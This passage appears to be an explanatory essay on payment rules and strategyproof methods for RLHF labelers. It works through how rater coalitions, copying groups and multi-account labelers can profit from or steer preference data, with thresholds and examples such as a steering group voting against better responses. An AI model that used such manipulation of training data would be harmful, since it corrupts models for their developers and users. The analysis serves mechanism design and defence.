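where a match counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Raters don't know which items the platform will use for which part.

In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, one rater labels items A and B, and another labels B, C and D. Both answer "1" on B, which earns each of them 1, minus the chance that their answers to items they don't share match. The first rater answers "0" on A, and the second answers "0" on C and "1" on D, so that chance is half, and each rater's expected pay is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both answered "1" on every item, each rater's expected pay would be 1 − 1 = 0.

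In the balanced example, two honest raters match on 58% of shared items and on 50% of pairs of different items, and they earn 8 cents per item for the 8-point difference. Raters who always click left or click at random earn nothing on average, and a lone rater who reverses their answers among honest raters loses 8 cents per item. Two honest raters who are right 90% of the time earn 32 cents, so the rule also pays more for careful work.

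Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that, under their payment rule for questions with two possible answers, raters earn more by all being honest than by any other joint strategy, except that they would earn the same if everyone reversed every answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a large class of rules can't pay strictly more for honesty than for an agreed relabelling of the answers when the rules are designed without knowing how often each answer should occur. A few questions with known answers would expose a workforce that had reversed everything.

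Scales are harder to handle than two-way questions because neighbouring answers tend to occur together. If one rater gives an essay 1 out of 5, another may give it a 2. Raters could then earn more under the 2013 rule by agreeing to report 1 whenever they thought 1 or 2. The Correlated Agreement rule, from Shnayder and colleagues, removes this incentive by counting two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Under their assumptions, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and answering without looking always pays less.

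Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition required by the 2013 rule held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of those with more. Preference projects that ask raters how much better one response is than another could have the same problem.

People may not respond to payment rules as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants told the truth more often when their pay was fixed than when it was set by peer prediction. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty could be a good strategy.

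### Colluders who recognise the item

Colluders can read the prompts, so they can coordinate item by item despite the random ordering meant to prevent it. The proofs exclude this possibility by treating items as interchangeable apart from what raters think of them. For example, colluders could agree to pick the left response whenever the prompt has an even number of words. Every member would then give the same, effectively random answer to each item without exchanging messages while working.

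Two members match on every shared item and on half of all pairs of different items, so they earn 50 cents when the platform compares them with each other. A member and an honest rater match half the time in both cases and earn nothing. If the group makes up a share g of the pool and the platform pairs raters at random, the average pay in cents is

- for a colluder: 50g
- for an honest rater: 8(1 − g)

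These are equal when g = 8/58, so colluders earn more than honest raters once they exceed about 14% of the pool. They must exceed 16% to earn more than the 8 cents that everyone would earn if the whole pool were honest.

That would take six people on a team of 40 like InstructGPT's, but nearly 900 accounts in a workforce the size of HelpSteer3's. If only 200 people had qualified for a topic, 28 accounts would be enough. A smaller group could still profit by working faster. If colluders make up 5% of the pool, each earns 2.5 cents per item while an honest rater earns 7.6, so a colluder who works more than about three times as fast as an honest rater earns more per hour.

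The 14% threshold also assumes that the group's shared answer carries no information about the item. If one member instead judges each item honestly and the others copy, members still earn 50 cents when paired with each other, but they also earn 8 cents when paired with honest raters.

| Group's share of the pool | Honest rater, beside colluders who share random answers | Colluder who shares random answers | Colluder who copies one honest judgment |
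|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (40 accounts among 6,400) | 8.0 cents | 0.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
| 5% | 7.6 cents | 2.5 cents | 10.1 cents |
| 14% | 6.9 cents | 7.0 cents | 13.9 cents |
| 20% | 6.4 cents | 10.0 cents | 16.4 cents |

Copying a competent member therefore pays better than answering honestly and independently at any group size, although the advantage is tiny for a small group. If a chatbot is as accurate as a careful person, raters who all ask it also earn more than raters who think for themselves, even without forming a group. Under the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, raters would earn nothing for simply repeating a chatbot's answers, but only if the platform had a similar chatbot to compare them with.

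Shnayder and colleagues call this weakness "unintended signals". Their rule discourages it if reporting the intended judgment pays more than any alternative could. On questions with two possible answers, raters can earn at most 50 cents from any shared signal, and honest raters earn that much only if they never make mistakes.

### What pairing, audits and penalties change

The group's share of the pool matters because raters are paired at random. If members could choose their items and be paired mostly with each other, they would earn close to 50 cents whatever the group's size.

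Audits lower the colluders' pay further. Suppose the platform compares a share c of answers with a trusted answer that is always right. An honest rater matches it 70% of the time, which is worth 20 cents after subtracting chance, while a shared random answer is worth nothing. For a group with 20% of the pool, honesty pays better if

20c + 6.4(1 − c) > 10(1 − c)

so the platform would have to audit more than 15% of answers. If it made audited items worth ten times as much, 1.8% would be enough. But a failed audit would then cost a rater $5, and honest raters would fail 30% of them.

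Audits don't remove the advantage of copying a competent member of a colluding group, because the copied answer does as well in an audit as an honest one. The rule studied by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown pays a bonus only for matching trusted answers, so members get no bonus for matching each other, but copying would still save them work.

The form of the bonus also affects how much a company gains from extra checks. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with a rater's audit score. They measure how far each falls short of what a company could achieve if it could observe the quality of the work directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half under the all-or-nothing bonus. This result concerns raters who save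 effort, not raters who collude.

Fines could make collusion unprofitable at a lower audit rate, but a platform can usually withhold only what it still owes, and someone with 40 accounts can abandon the ones that get caught. A platform could ask for a deposit, but that would be hard on honest raters who need the work.

### Rules designed for coalitions

Some research on payment rules assumes that raters may collude. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, consider several kinds of collusion, ask whether a payment rule can resist each one, and use an algorithm to find an efficient rule. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, study a crowd that mixes self-interested raters with adversaries who may collude to disrupt the system. They use robust learning to keep honesty the best-paid stable outcome, up to a small error that typically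 shrinks as the numbers of raters and tasks grow. This preserves the self-interested raters' incentive to be honest but doesn't give the adversaries a reason to stop disrupting the system.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) gives a formula for how many colluders a payment rule can tolerate. The raters are computers on a blockchain, paid to check other computers' work. The rule scores each report against every other report on the same item and averages the scores. Each score lies between −N and N. If everyone else is honest, an honest report earns at least δ on average after the cost of the work, and any other strategy loses at least δ.

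One dishonest participant among n can change another's average score by at most 2N/(n − 1). Honesty therefore remains the best choice as long as the number of colluding and malicious participants is at most

δ(n − 1) / (2N)

In our balanced example, with no cost of effort, the best such rule has δ/N of about 0.074. The guarantee then allows for misbehaviour by up to 3.7% of the other raters, or one person on a team of 40. This is much lower than 14% because the misbehaviour can be of any kind, not just shared random answers.

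Zhao and colleagues prove that a group within this limit can't raise its total pay by lying, as long as its members don't use what the others saw. They call this weak collusion-proofness. Copying groups do share what they see, and Zhao and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

They also show why it is hard. When the number of participants is large, a group's total pay depends almost entirely on its average report. If its members disagree about an item, they can therefore all report one member's answer and lose very little. For c colluders, honest reporting can beat the best uniform report by at most

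2c(c − 1)N / (n − 1)

With five colluders among 100 participants, that is about 0.08N per member. The limit applies to every rule that averages pairwise scores. In our example, uniform reporting pays more than honest reporting.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can create identities freely. Zhao and colleagues rely on the blockchain to make each additional identity or vote costly, and they count any remaining Sybil identities as malicious participants. A rating platform would need another way to make accounts costly.

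### When pay isn't the point

Peer prediction assumes that raters care about their answers only because of the pay. Shnayder and colleagues note that this assumption excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. A steering group has the same kind of motive, so a payment rule's effect on it depends on how much pay it would have to give up by misreporting.

Suppose a steering group does 10% of the work and answers honestly except on a topic that makes up 5% of items, where it always votes against the better response. On that topic, a member earns 50 cents when paired with another member and loses 20 cents when paired with an honest rater, an average loss of 13 cents. Across all topics, the member's average pay falls from 8 cents to just under 7. Anyone with a commercial or political interest in the model would probably accept that loss.

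If the group supplies more than 28.6% of the labels on the topic, the payment rule pays its members more there than it pays honest raters. The group also starts to win the majority vote at that same share.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, studies how to make honesty each labeler's best choice without using payments. Each of k labelers has their own preferences and wants the model to satisfy them. The aim is to maximise social welfare, the labelers' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the others report.

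The researchers show that one labeler who lies can do serious damage to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's preferences separately and then adds them up. Suppose nine labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, while a tenth wants only a particular slogan. Response A is accurate. Response B is inaccurate and full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. It also contains a faint trace of the slogan, worth 0.01 to the tenth labeler.

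If everyone is honest, A gets a total score of almost 9 and B gets 0.01. The tenth labeler can pretend to care strongly about bullet points by choosing the response with more of them almost every time. If this leads the method to assign a weight of 9, B narrowly wins, and total satisfaction drops from almost 9 to 0.01. Making the trace of the slogan smaller makes the outcome even worse, which is why the conference abstract says that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare".

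The lie works because the method takes each labeler's intensity at face value. Pooling all the labels, as ordinary reward-model training does, would limit its effect. If the two responses in each comparison differed in only one feature, bullet points would win 55% of the time, because one labeler in ten would always choose them and the rest would be indifferent. Bullet points would then get a weight of 0.2, compared with about 0.9 for accuracy.

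MaxMin-RLHF, the method for protecting groups with different preferences, can also reward lying. In the paper's example, a labeler pretends to dislike part of a compromise. The method then avoids the compromise because it appears to be bad for the labeler, and this raises the labeler's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75.

### The price of a strategyproof method

In the worst case, any strategyproof method provably ends up with only 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With 40 labelers, that is 2.5%.

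The proof treats training as an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can choose among at least three options and never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. Suppose that voter slightly prefers option 1 to option 2, while everyone else loves option 2 and gets almost nothing from option 1. The rule picks option 1, which satisfies one voter, even though option 2 would have satisfied all k. A similar argument covers methods that choose partly at random. The result describes a worst case, and real disagreements will rarely be this extreme.

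To avoid this trade-off, the researchers assume that the model's features can vary independently. A model could then be made longer without becoming more detailed, or friendlier without becoming more flattering. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate from each labeler's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
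3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

Using the median instead of the average limits what a labeler can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five labelers report weights for answer length of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favour longer answers. If the first labeler reports −10 instead of −2, the average falls to −1 but the median stays at 1. That labeler can move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which pushes the model further from what they want.

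With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. With real data, estimation errors leave some room for lying. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most that one labeler can gain is

κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the possible models well. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

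The guarantee on social welfare is harder to use. With k labelers who each supply n comparisons, one part of the possible shortfall is proportional to k/√n, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing. This favours small teams whose members each label a lot. In a project like HelpSteer3, with 6,400 raters and about 25 labels each, k/√n is about 1,280, and 25 comparisons are far too few to estimate a person's weights on hundreds of features.

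The proof that the method approaches the best model as labelers and data increase assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which happens when opinions are roughly symmetric. But if 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is 0.6 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The method would then ignore a minority with a strong need, such as the low-income students who depend on hearing about the Pell Grant.

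### One liar, a coalition, or one person with many names

The paper's guarantee is that one labeler can't gain by lying if everyone else's reports stay fixed. This holds even when the other reports are dishonest, so it covers each member of a colluding group individually, but it doesn't rule out a gain for the group as a whole.

A rule is coalition-proof if no group can coordinate its lies so that all its members benefit. The paper doesn't prove this property, and a small example shows that the median rule lacks it. Suppose the model can either promote (+1) or criticise (−1) each of two companies.

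| Labeler | Weight on company X | Weight on company Y | Satisfaction if all are honest | Satisfaction if the first two collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of X | +3 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Supporter of Y | −1 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| User who wants neither promoted | −5 | −5 | +10 | −10 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and the model criticises both companies. Neither supporter can gain by lying alone. If only the supporter of X claimed to like Y too, the model would promote Y and still criticise X, and that supporter's satisfaction would fall from −2 to −4. But if both supporters claim to like both companies, both medians become positive and the model promotes both. The two supporters gain, but total satisfaction falls from 6 to −6.

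A group of labelers who all want the same outcome can steer the median without lying. The sign of the median depends on which side has more labelers, so the group needs the same share to win as in a simple majority vote. Exaggerating doesn't give the group more influence over the median, but recruiting more members does.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. The paper doesn't prove this either, since its definition of strategyproofness assumes a fixed set of labelers. In the example about length, the labeler with a weight of −2 could open two more accounts and answer honestly from all three. The seven weights would then be −2, −2, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median would change from 1 to −1. Every label would sincerely report someone's preference, so no test of honesty would reveal the problem.
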